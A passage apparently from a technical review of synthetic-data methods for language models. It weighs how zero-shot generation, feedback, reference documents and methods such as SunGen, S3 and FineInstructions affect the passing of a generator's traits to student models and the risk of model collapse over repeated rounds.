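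For such students, zero-shot generation has the most opportunity to pass on a trait, because the generator writes every word. Feedback is unlikely to remove a trait unless the signal happens to measure it, and Hu and colleagues' selection experiment suggests that a biased judge could add one. Reference documents help to the extent that the generated examples keep their wording, so FineInstructions, which copies most of each answer from a web page, should be safer than a method that rewrites the page. Blank and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a biased generator can also carry its trait.

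Collapse occurs only over repeated rounds, so it can't affect a single zero-shot dataset, although that dataset can lack the same rare texts from the start. Over several rounds, zero-shot generation is the most vulnerable method because it uses no outside data. SunGen and ProGen would add little protection, since their validation examples also come from the generator. S3 and LLM2LLM check students against real examples, which can restore a missing category only if those examples include it. An attribute list that names westerns would keep them in the data but wouldn't preserve the variety among them.

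Methods that draw on fresh documents in every round should be the safest, as long as people wrote them. As more of the web comes from language models, a new crawl may include the output of earlier generators, so a user who wants human-written data would have to keep an older collection.
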